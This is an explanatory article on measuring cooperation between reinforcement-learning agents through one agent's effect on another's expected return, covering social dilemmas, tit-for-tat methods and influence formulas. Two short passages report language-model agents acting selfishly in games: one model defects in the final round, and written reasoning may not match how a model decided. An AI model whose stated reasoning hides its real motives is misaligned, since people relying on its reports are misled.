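# Measuring cooperation by one agent's effect on another's expected return in reinforcement learning

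## What is a social dilemma in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring high scores. When several agents learn in a shared world, each with its own score, they can help or hinder one another. An observer may want to know which is happening, but it is not obvious how to tell from behaviour alone whether one agent is cooperating with another. Counting cooperative moves works in a game with a move called "cooperate", but not in a game of a thousand steps in which agents walk about a grid, turn and pick up apples, because none of these actions is labelled as cooperative.

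Cooperation can be measured by how much an agent's action raises or lowers the reward that another agent can expect from then on. This measure builds on a few standard quantities of reinforcement learning, and most experiments with it use the same few games.

### Return, value and advantage

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual model for a single agent. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing this policy.

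An agent that chased only the next reward would fail at anything that takes patience. What it tries to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Chance plays a part in most games, so the useful quantities are averages. The state value $V(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ now, whether or not its policy favours that action, and goes back to its policy afterwards. The difference between the two is the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines as

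$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the agent does on average in that state.

Suppose an agent stands beside a tree with one unripe apple. It can eat the apple now for a reward of 1, or wait one step and eat it ripe for a reward of 2. There are no other rewards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then $Q(\text{eat}) = 1$ and $Q(\text{wait}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the agent's policy is to eat at once three times out of four, the state's value is $V = 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.8 = 1.2$. Eating has an advantage of −0.2 and waiting an advantage of +0.6. If the agent then learns to wait every time, $V$ rises to 1.8 and the advantage of waiting falls to zero, although $Q(\text{wait})$ is still 1.8. The advantage of waiting changes because it is measured relative to the expected return of the agent's current policy.

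### Many agents, each with its own reward

With more than one agent, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. All agents act at the same time, and their joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$. Du and colleagues classify these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game all agents share one reward, and in a competitive game the rewards sum to zero. All other games are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Asking whether a self-interested agent is cooperating makes much sense only in mixed-motive games.

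An agent's expected return in a Markov game depends on what all the agents do, so Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, write each player's value as a function of both players' policies. The Q-value of agent $j$, written $Q_j^{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s, \mathbf{a})$, is the return $j$ can expect if all agents take the actions $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

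Now a neighbour stands beside the apple tree. If the first agent waits, its Q-value is still 1.8 when the neighbour leaves the apple alone, but 0 when the neighbour eats it. The neighbour's choice alone changes the first agent's expected return by 1.8. Influence on return measures changes like this one.

Real experiments are more complicated than the tree. All the agents are learning, so their policies change, and every Q-value changes with them. Often no agent sees the whole state either. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), for example, each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 cells on a larger map.

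### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, takes a single step. Each of two prisoners either stays silent, which counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, or confesses, which counts as defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the payoffs below, and later work on influence kept them. The row player's payoff comes first.

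| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets −2, but each would have gotten −1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-step game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

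Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define a social dilemma using four payoffs: $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ (temptation) for the lone defector, and $S$ (sucker) for the lone cooperator. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection ($R > P$), being the lone cooperator ($R > S$), or taking turns exploiting each other ($2R > T + S$). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with one ($T > R$), or fear, if mutual defection is better than being the lone cooperator ($P > S$), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

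With these payoffs, defecting always gains the defector 1 point and costs the other player 2, whatever the other player chooses.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. The simplest way to do so is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move. As a policy, tit-for-tat is deterministic, and its state is just the previous pair of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that some memory is necessary, since an agent cannot respond to earlier cooperation that its state does not record.

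With the discount factor $\gamma = 0.96$ that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting against tit-for-tat lowers a player's own return. Two tit-for-tat players each collect −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a return of −48. A single defection gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when the other player retaliates, so it would raise the player's return only if $\gamma$ were below one half.

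Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and Axelrod attributed its success to four features. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes the strategy as nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (it is easy to understand and adapt to), provocable (it retaliates) and forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the other player does).

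Ordinary learning agents seldom learn to cooperate on their own. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of them on the repeated game 50 times, and the average reward was −1.98 per round, almost the same as under permanent mutual defection. They attribute this to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its environment. When each agent instead accounted for how its own play would affect the other's next learning step, the average rose to −1.06.

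### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

A sequential social dilemma has the same conflict of interests, spread over many steps. Each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all restrain themselves. Work on influence and reciprocity often uses three such games, all played on a grid.

Coins, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced, is the closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A red and a blue player move about a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin. If the coin was of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The rates are those of the matrix above, 1 gained and 2 taken. (Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give the penalty as 1 in their main text and 2 in a figure caption. Their remark that indiscriminate collecting nets zero holds only if it is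 2.)

Suppose one of the two players picks up a coin at every step and the two colours are equally common. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives each player an average of 0.5 per step if both take only their own colour, and 0 if both take either colour. If only one player takes both colours and wins half the races for the other's coins, the same method gives that player an average of 0.75 and the other −0.25, so the outcomes rank as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper gives 1.5 for the player who takes both colours, apparently because it does not weight each colour by how often it appears, but the ranking is the same.

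Harm is easy to see in Coins. A player walks onto a coin, and the other player's score drops by 2. Help is harder to see because no action gives the other player points, so a player can help only by leaving a coin alone.

In Cleanup, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. The apples grow in a field, and how fast they grow depends on a river elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the river, growth slows in proportion, and it stops once the waste passes a certain level. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, which has five players and episodes of 1,000 steps, each episode starts with the waste just past that level, so no agent can earn anything until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning earns no points, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agents are near them.

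This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give something up to provide a good that everyone shares. Players help by removing waste, but the benefit reaches the others late and is spread thinly among them. Players do most of the harm by staying among the apples while others do the work. They can also fine each other directly with a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 point from the player who uses it.

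Harvest also has apples, but no river. An empty spot regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it. Hughes and colleagues set that probability, per time step, at 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and 0 with none. Eating from a dense patch does little damage, but once the last apple in a patch is eaten, the patch can't regrow for the rest of the episode. Economists call this a commons dilemma because each player is tempted to use up a resource they all depend on. Helping again means holding back, here by leaving apples that have few neighbours. But a cooperative agent still has to eat, and the harm done by picking an apple can differ greatly between spots only a few cells apart. Agents can use the fining beam in Harvest too.

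Agents that learn only from their own reward do badly in all three games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on current versions of the games, once with each agent rewarded for its own results and once with every agent receiving the group's total. Shared reward raised the mean return from 39 to 164 in Coins, from 67 to 420 in an open-field version of Harvest, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. Agents in Cleanup did better still, reaching about 1,780, when they valued a point for a neighbour at half a point of their own. Full sharing probably did worse because an agent that receives only the group's total has trouble telling which of its actions earned reward, and can rely on others to do the work.

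Researchers do not quite agree on what kind of dilemma Harvest is. Guo and colleagues found fear but not greed in it. An agent does better by cooperating as long as everyone else cooperates, but one defector is enough to ruin the field. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), an agent always gained by defecting, however many others had defected. The whole difference may be that each team trained its own cooperators and defectors. Cleanup shows the reverse of what Guo and colleagues found in Harvest. In the *SocialJax* version, greed tempts an agent to defect once enough others are cleaning, and apples grow only if at least three agents clean.

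These games are still hard for newer systems. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current language models on variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials on the same map. In nearly every Cleanup team, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. Every Harvest team stripped its orchard before the trial ended, though teams of Claude Opus 5.5 took much longer because they waited for apples to regrow.

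Guo and colleagues then mixed five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The river stayed productive, but Claude's own return fell far below its return among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped holding back and wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". The mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the teams that had never held back.

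## Why are "cooperate" and "defect" hard to apply to long games?

Picking an apple in Harvest can be harmless or ruinous, and an observer cannot tell which from the move alone. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* that cooperation plays out over time and does not happen at any single moment. Researchers still use the words "cooperate" and "defect", but they usually apply them to something bigger than a move, such as a whole policy or a stretch of past rewards.

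### Sorting whole policies

Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of policies. They pick a number that describes an agent's behaviour and set two thresholds on it. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, and each player can fire a beam in the direction it faces. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. The shooter earns no points for this, but has the apples to itself until the other player returns.

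For Gathering, the number is a policy's aggressiveness, $\alpha(\pi)$, which is the number of times the policy fires the beam divided by the time that both players spend in the game. The policy is cooperative if $\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c$ and defecting if $\alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d$. A policy between the two thresholds is neither.

Once policies are sorted into two classes, the long game can be reduced to a two-by-two matrix. Leibo and colleagues drew policies from each class, had them play an episode against each other, and entered the rewards as estimates of $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$, repeating this until the averages settled. Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. For this step, though, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by training environment, using those trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators and those trained with scarce apples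 and long removals as defectors. The two kinds of environment did produce different rates of beam use, but the labels describe how a policy was trained rather than how it behaves.

The bigger problem is that each game needs its own measure. In Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near the prey at the moment of capture, Leibo and colleagues counted wolves per capture instead. Beam use would be a poor guide to cooperation in Cleanup or Harvest, where a player can use the beam to fine someone who strips the orchard. Even in Gathering, a count of beam shots includes misses and ignores a player who never fires but takes every apple the other is walking towards. The count also describes a policy as a whole, whereas a partner that wants to reciprocate help has to know during the game which actions helped.

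### Two trained policies and a switch between them

Another approach is to produce one example of cooperation and one of selfishness, and then see which of them a player's behaviour resembles.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defined cooperative and competitive planning for short grid games. Each player gets 10 points for reaching its own goal square and loses 1 point for each attempted move. The round ends as soon as either player reaches its goal, so both can score only by arriving on the same turn. To plan cooperatively, an agent works out how a single planner controlling both players would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, $U_G = wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$, and then carries out its own half of the plan. To plan competitively, it assumes that the other player will head straight for its goal and ignore everyone else, and it chooses its best reply.

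After each round the agent applies Bayes' rule, $P(I \mid D) \propto P(D \mid I)\,P(I)$, to judge which kind of planning $I$ best explains the moves $D$ that it saw. It can then play tit-for-tat with plans in place of moves. About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds, and the correlation between the model's predicted cooperation and actual cooperation across pairs was 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. In the two games that were social dilemmas, no model with only one kind of planning got above 0.45. To score the human players, however, the researchers counted a round as cooperative if both players reached their goals, which is easy to do when a round takes a handful of moves and has one obvious good ending.

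Lerer and Peysakhovich moved the judgement inside a single long game. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, begins with two rounds of training in which an agent plays against a copy of itself. When each copy receives only its own reward, the result is a selfish policy, $\pi^D$. When each receives the sum of both rewards, the result is a cooperative policy, $\pi^C$. The agent then meets an unknown partner. It starts with $\pi^C$ and keeps an account of what the partner gains by departing from $\pi^C$. Each entry in the account is a debit, which the agent works out as follows:

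1. It observes the partner's action $a'$ and looks up the action $a^C$ that the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If the two are the same, the debit is zero.
2. If they differ, the agent simulates many copies of the game from the current state. In half of them the partner begins with $a'$, and in the other half with $a^C$. After that first action, both players follow their cooperative policies in every copy.
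3. The agent averages the partner's total reward over each half and subtracts:

$$d = Q^{CC}_{\text{partner}}(s, a') - Q^{CC}_{\text{partner}}(s, a^C)$$

4. It adds $d$ to a running total. As long as the total stays below a fixed threshold, the agent keeps cooperating. (Zhou and colleagues later kept a running balance too, but of influence on return.)
5. When the total passes the threshold, the agent calculates how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained, by some safety factor above 1. It plays $\pi^D$ for that many steps, clears the account and goes back to cooperating.

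With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the partner gains 1 point by defecting alone and loses 1 point for each round of mutual defection that replaces mutual cooperation. If the safety factor is 1.5, the agent punishes for two rounds.

The agent could skip the simulation and check whether the partner's action matches $\pi^C$. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried that too, with a strategy they call Grim, which switches permanently to selfish play the first time the partner does anything that $\pi^C$ would not. The table gives their results in points per game of Coins.

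| Strategy | Score against itself | Score against a defector, relative to two defectors | What a partner gains by cooperating with it instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

There are many ways to walk to a coin, and two agents that had learned to cooperate separately did not always take the same one. Grim, which defects permanently after its partner's first defection, counted the first harmless difference as a defection, so it did no better than constant defection. The debit for such a difference averages out to zero, because the partner gets the same reward either way.

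The debit measures the partner's gain, though, not the other player's loss. In Coins, the debit for taking the other player's coin is about 1, and would still be about 1 if the other player lost 20 points instead of 2. In Cleanup, a player loses about 1 point by using the fining beam, so an unprovoked fine would have a debit of about −1 and would count in that player's favour.

The debit is the right quantity for Lerer and Peysakhovich's purpose. They wanted to deter cheating, so the punishment had to outweigh the cheater's gain, however much harm the cheating did. They prove that if mutual cooperation is sufficiently better for the partner than mutual defection, even a partner who knows everything does best to cooperate whenever the agent does. In Coins, a selfish agent also learned to cooperate when it trained against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, whereas it learned to exploit an unconditional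 cooperator. (Eccles and colleagues later used the method as a comparison for their own reciprocating agents in that game.) But to judge how well its partner has treated it, an agent needs to look at its own return, which the debit does not include.

The method also assumes that there is essentially one way to cooperate. Any player's half of one cooperative pair of policies must work with the other half of any other pair, and all pairs must divide the total reward in the same way. Coins satisfies this, since each player has its own colour. The assumption fails in one of the grid games of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, where the players can pass each other if both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but get in each other's way if they choose differently. It probably fails in Cleanup too, because with two players, either one could clean while the other eats, and the total reward would be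 the same but a different player would get more of it. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that such games pose a coordination problem as well as a cooperation problem, but they don't address it.

### Judging a partner by one's own past reward

Calculating debits takes a lot of computation and requires the agent to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer dropped both requirements in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017). Their agent has the same two policies but chooses between them based on its total reward so far. It cooperates if the total is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly.

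The threshold comes from simulated games. At each time step $t$ it is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar{R}^{\,t}_{CC} + \lambda\,\bar{R}^{\,t}_{CD},$$

where $\bar{R}^{\,t}_{CC}$ is a low percentile of what the agent has usually earned by then if both players cooperate, and $\bar{R}^{\,t}_{CD}$ is its average if it cooperates and the partner does not. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how lenient the agent is. A low percentile keeps the agent from turning on a cooperative partner after ordinary bad luck.

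They tested this in Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperative player lets the young fish swim across for the other player to catch. With the tenth percentile and $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from taking full advantage of it.

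The reward-watching agent did about as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A partner gained 3.3 points by cooperating with the reward-watching agent instead of defecting, compared with 2.6 for approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the losses random, so that the opponent had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is still 2 points on average. Over games of 1,000 steps, a partner of the reward-watching agent now did 5.7 points better by defecting. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a partner still gained 2.5 points by cooperating, because that method's debits depend on expected rewards.

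Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a game in which one player chooses between two dice to decide how to split some money. The first die usually gives an even split, and the second usually doesn't. If the player picks the first die but it happens to give an uneven split, an agent that judges by its own reward will treat that player as a defector.

A debit evaluates a single action by its expected consequences, but only for the partner who took it. The agent's reward total reflects what happened to the agent, but it combines the effects of the partner's behaviour, the agent's own choices and chance, and it is available only after any harm has occurred.

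### A scale from 0 to 1

Perhaps two labels are simply too few. In the continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, each player picks a level of cooperation between 0 (full defection) and 1 (full cooperation). If player A chooses level $a$ and player B chooses $b$, A's payoff is

$$p_A(a,b) = abR + a(1-b)S + (1-a)bT + (1-a)(1-b)P.$$

Sreenivas and Rao (2019), in *Egocentric Bias and Doubt in Cognitive Agents*, take this formula from Verhoeff and use the common values $R=3$, $T=5$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. If both players choose 0.5, each gets 2.25. If A then raises its choice to 1, A's payoff falls to 1.5 and B's rises to 4.

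Reciprocity is simple in this game because players can see each other's cooperation levels. An agent in Sreenivas and Rao's simulations averages a partner's last few levels to form an opinion of it, combines that with its friends' opinions, and cooperates at the resulting level.

The formula also gives the expected payoff when A cooperates with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, so the scale only blends two moves that already had labels. A player's level also doesn't determine by itself how much the other player is helped. With these payoffs, raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.4 points for a partner who fully defects and 0.3 for one who fully cooperates.

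No player in Gathering announces a level, so one has to infer it from behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built a system to do this. They trained a cooperative policy $\pi^c$ and a defecting policy $\pi^d$ by changing how much weight each agent's training reward gave to the other player, and filled in the space between them by mixing:

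$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^c + (1-w)\,\pi^d$$

The weight $w$ is the policy's "cooperation degree". A neural network was trained to recognise it from a sequence of game states, using only games played by the two pure policies, labelled 1 and 0. The network's output on mixed policies rose almost linearly with $w$. An agent with this detector set its own cooperation degree slightly above its partner's. Two such agents reached full cooperation even if both started out defecting.

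This works well, but only within narrow limits. Wang and colleagues caution that the degrees only rank policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. The end points also vary between games, so a degree of 0 in one game is not comparable to a degree of 0 in another. In their Apple-Pear game, where each player prefers a different fruit, the fully cooperative policy came from training that weighted both players' rewards equally, and the fully defecting one from training that gave the agent's own reward three times the weight of its partner's. In Gathering, the fully cooperative policy came from training that gave the other player's reward half the weight of the agent's own, and the fully defecting one from training that ignored the other player's reward.

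Another problem in Apple-Pear is that an agent close to its favourite fruit will take it whether or not its policy is cooperative, and the detector tends to classify this as cooperation. This is a measurement error, because the agent is only taking the fruit it prefers. The error happened to be useful, since it made the partner more cooperative and helped the two agents escape mutual defection.

### Counting cooperative moves in language models

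Recent evaluations of language-model agents mostly go back to counting actions. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games. Fixed rules convert the moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma into rates of cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness. A public goods game has a free-riding rate, and a game of harvesting from a shared stock has a frequency of over-harvesting. Each game needs its own rules, as in the work of Leibo and colleagues, but the actions are much easier to interpret than steps on a grid. In the harvesting game, for example, a player states how much it will take, from 0 to 10.

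Xie and colleagues do not think counting cooperative moves is enough. In their example, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both knew that the tenth would be the last. Kimi cooperated nine times and then defected, so its cooperation rate was 90%. But when another model graded the self-interest in Kimi's written reasoning from 0 to 100, it gave 34 for the first three rounds, 63 for the next six and 94 for the last. The benchmark therefore scores models' written reasoning and their messages to each other as well as their moves.

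That is useful for predicting betrayal if the written reasons can be trusted, but Xie and colleagues caution that the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision. It also doesn't measure how much each move helped. Kimi's nine cooperative moves gave GPT-5.1 higher payoffs than defection would have, whatever Kimi's motive.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, labels strategies instead of moves. Language-model agents haggle, organise labour action or agree on a pub with other agents in situations that a model narrates in prose. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance. An agent's score is the proportion of all agents in the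 scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies, so it depends partly on what the others choose.

Smith and colleagues openly rely on prior knowledge of what counts as cooperative. This is reasonable because it lets them avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cooperative policy requires that comparison, because maximising the sum of two rewards treats a point for one player as equal to a point for the other. But the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are available only because the designers built each scenario around them. Nobody has such labels for every path an agent might take across the map in Harvest.

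### What a score for each action would need

A score that didn't use the labels "cooperate" and "defect" would have to apply to any action in any state, including a step towards the river or a bite of an apple. It would also have to measure the action's effect on the recipient's return. Taking the other player's coin in Coins should then score about −2, and an unprovoked fine in Cleanup about −50, whatever the actor gained or lost. The score is in the recipient's own points, so calculating it doesn't require adding the two players' rewards together.

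It would also have to account for future rewards, as the debit does, because the benefits of cleaning the river come late. The random version of Pong shows that rewards already received can be badly misleading over a game of 1,000 steps.

The hardest part of scoring cooperation is deciding what counts as zero. A debit of zero means that the partner did as well as it would have by taking the cooperative policy's action, while a cooperation degree of zero is set by a policy trained to be selfish. Without such example policies, the score has to compare an action with others the actor could have taken in the same state. For example, whether leaving a coin alone counts as help depends on whether it is compared with taking the coin.

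## How is one agent's influence on another's return defined?

A natural zero point is the recipient's expected return if the actor does what it usually does in that state. An action then scores above zero if it raises the recipient's expected return above that baseline, and below zero if it lowers it.

### The recipient's Q-value minus an average

Call the actor $i$ and the recipient $j$, and write $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except the actor. The actor's influence on the recipient's return is

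$$I_{i\to j}(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_j^{\boldsymbol\pi}(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid s)\,Q_j^{\boldsymbol\pi}\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big).$$

The first term is the recipient's expected return given the actions everyone actually took. The second term is the baseline, which averages the recipient's Q-value over every action $b$ the actor could have chosen, with everyone else's actions held fixed. Each Q-value is weighted by the probability that the actor's policy gives to $b$. This is an on-policy baseline, and other baselines can give the same action a different score.

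The arrow in $I_{i\to j}$ always points from actor to recipient. Published notation is less consistent. Zhou and colleagues put the actor first and write $VI_{i|j}$ for $i$'s influence on $j$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, put the recipient first, so their $VoI_{2|1}$ is agent 1's effect on agent 2. (They are a different team from the one that built the cooperation detector for Gathering.)

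Take the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, with an actor who cooperates half the time.

| Recipient's move | Recipient's payoff if the actor cooperates | Recipient's payoff if the actor defects | Baseline | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The actor's score does not depend on the recipient's move, because the formula holds that move fixed in both terms. If the baseline instead averaged over both players' moves, and the recipient also cooperated half the time, the baseline would be −1.5. The actor's cooperation would then score +0.5 when the recipient cooperated and +1.5 when the recipient defected. The extra point comes from the recipient's own choice, so the actor should not get credit for it.

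If the actor cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating scores $2(1-p)$ and defecting scores $-2p$. Weighted by how often the actor does each, the two cancel:

$$p\cdot 2(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot(-2p) = 0.$$

In any game, the actor's scores average to zero in every state, because the baseline is the average of the first term over the actor's policy. The measure therefore shows whether an action raises or lowers the other agent's expected return relative to the average under the actor's policy, but not whether the policy itself is generous.

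The baseline matters for judging an action but not for choosing one. It is the same for all the actor's options, so subtracting it never changes which of them is best for the recipient. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use no baseline at all. Their agent sees only its own rewards, so it estimates the other agent's Q-value by reusing its own Q-function with the two players' actions swapped. It then adds the estimate to its own Q-value:

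$$Q_i(s,a^i,a^j) + \alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a^j,a^i)$$

Here $\hat a^j$ is the agent's prediction of how the other player will respond to $a^i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the other player's estimated return counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $\alpha = 1$ and a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth −1 − 1 = −2 and defecting is worth 0 − 3 = −3, so the agent cooperates. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same formula gives the agent a policy for punishing. The swap works only if the two players have the same actions and rank the outcomes the same way.

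An agent that reciprocates its partner's behavior needs the subtraction because every payoff in this Prisoner's Dilemma is zero or negative, including the −1 for mutual cooperation. If the agent treated every negative Q-value as harm, it would detect harm in almost every case.

### Effects now and effects later

Some actions change the recipient's reward at once, while others change only what can happen later. The formula splits into two matching parts. A Q-value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

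$$Q_j(s,\mathbf{a}) = r^j(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})\,V_j(s')$$

Now average both sides over the actor's action. The reward becomes an average reward, $\bar r^j(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})$, and the transition probability becomes a mixture:

$$\bar p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^{-i}) = \sum_b \pi^i(b\mid s)\,p\big(s'\mid s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b)\big)$$

The value $V_j(s')$ does not change, because it depends on which state the game reaches and not on how the game got there. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original one gives

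$$I_{i\to j}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \underbrace{r^j(s,\mathbf{a})-\bar r^j(s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})}_{\text{effect now}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})-\bar p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})\big]V_j(s')}_{\text{effect later}}.$$

In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, the whole score comes from the first part, whereas in Cleanup the score for cleaning comes almost entirely from the second. Suppose that cleaning the river doesn't change the recipient's immediate reward but raises its chance of getting an apple on the next step from 0.2 to 0.8. The apple is worth 1, there are no other rewards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The actor cleans half the time, so the average chance of an apple is 0.5. Cleaning then scores 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = +0.27, and not cleaning scores 0.9 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.27.

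The second part also includes the recipient's own later behaviour, so help scores lower when the recipient later reciprocates. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats with $\gamma = 0.96$, the recipient plays tit-for-tat, and the actor still cooperates at random half the time. If the actor cooperates now, the recipient gets 1 point more than the baseline. But in the next round the recipient will certainly cooperate, instead of doing so half the time, and it loses a point whenever it cooperates. Its expected loss is half a point, or 0.48 after discounting, so the actor's cooperation scores only +0.52.

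Zhou and colleagues print a different version of the second part, adapted from Wang and colleagues:

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\left(1-\frac{\bar p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}^{-i})}{p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})}\right)V(s')$$

Multiplying the bracket by $p(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ gives $p - \bar p$, as in the derivation above. The printed equation omits this factor, which Wang and colleagues include. Without it, cleaning would score +0.34 and not cleaning −1.35. The omission may be only a misprint, but Zhou and colleagues used the split form in their experiments with Coins, so anyone reimplementing the method should start from $p - \bar p$.

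Even with the missing factor restored, the version with the fraction also has no term for a next state that the actual action makes impossible. Suppose an apple can appear only if the actor cleans, and then with probability 0.8. The average chance of an apple is 0.4, so refusing to clean should score 0.9 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.36. For the state with an apple, however, the fraction has a zero denominator. A program that calculates the score only from states that can follow the actual action will skip that state and give the refusal a score of 0.

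### Value influence, niceness and Value of Interaction

The three published measures differ in how much of the situation they take as given. A maze task that Wang and colleagues designed is useful for comparing them. Two agents start in one room and must reach the other through a door that is open only while an agent stands on a switch.

Suppose the recipient is trying to get through the door, and the actor is on the switch. Getting through would give the recipient a return of 10 from the next step on, or 9 after discounting at 0.9, and staying behind would give it 0. Once on the switch, the actor stays there nine times in ten. The table shows the score for staying, under further assumptions explained below.

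| Measure | What it takes as given | What its baseline averages out | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value influence | The whole state and the other agents' actions | The actor's action | +0.9 |
| Niceness | The actor's own state | The actor's action, and everything the actor's state leaves open | +0.45 |
| Value of Interaction | The recipient's own state, action and next state | The actor's state and action | +7.2 |

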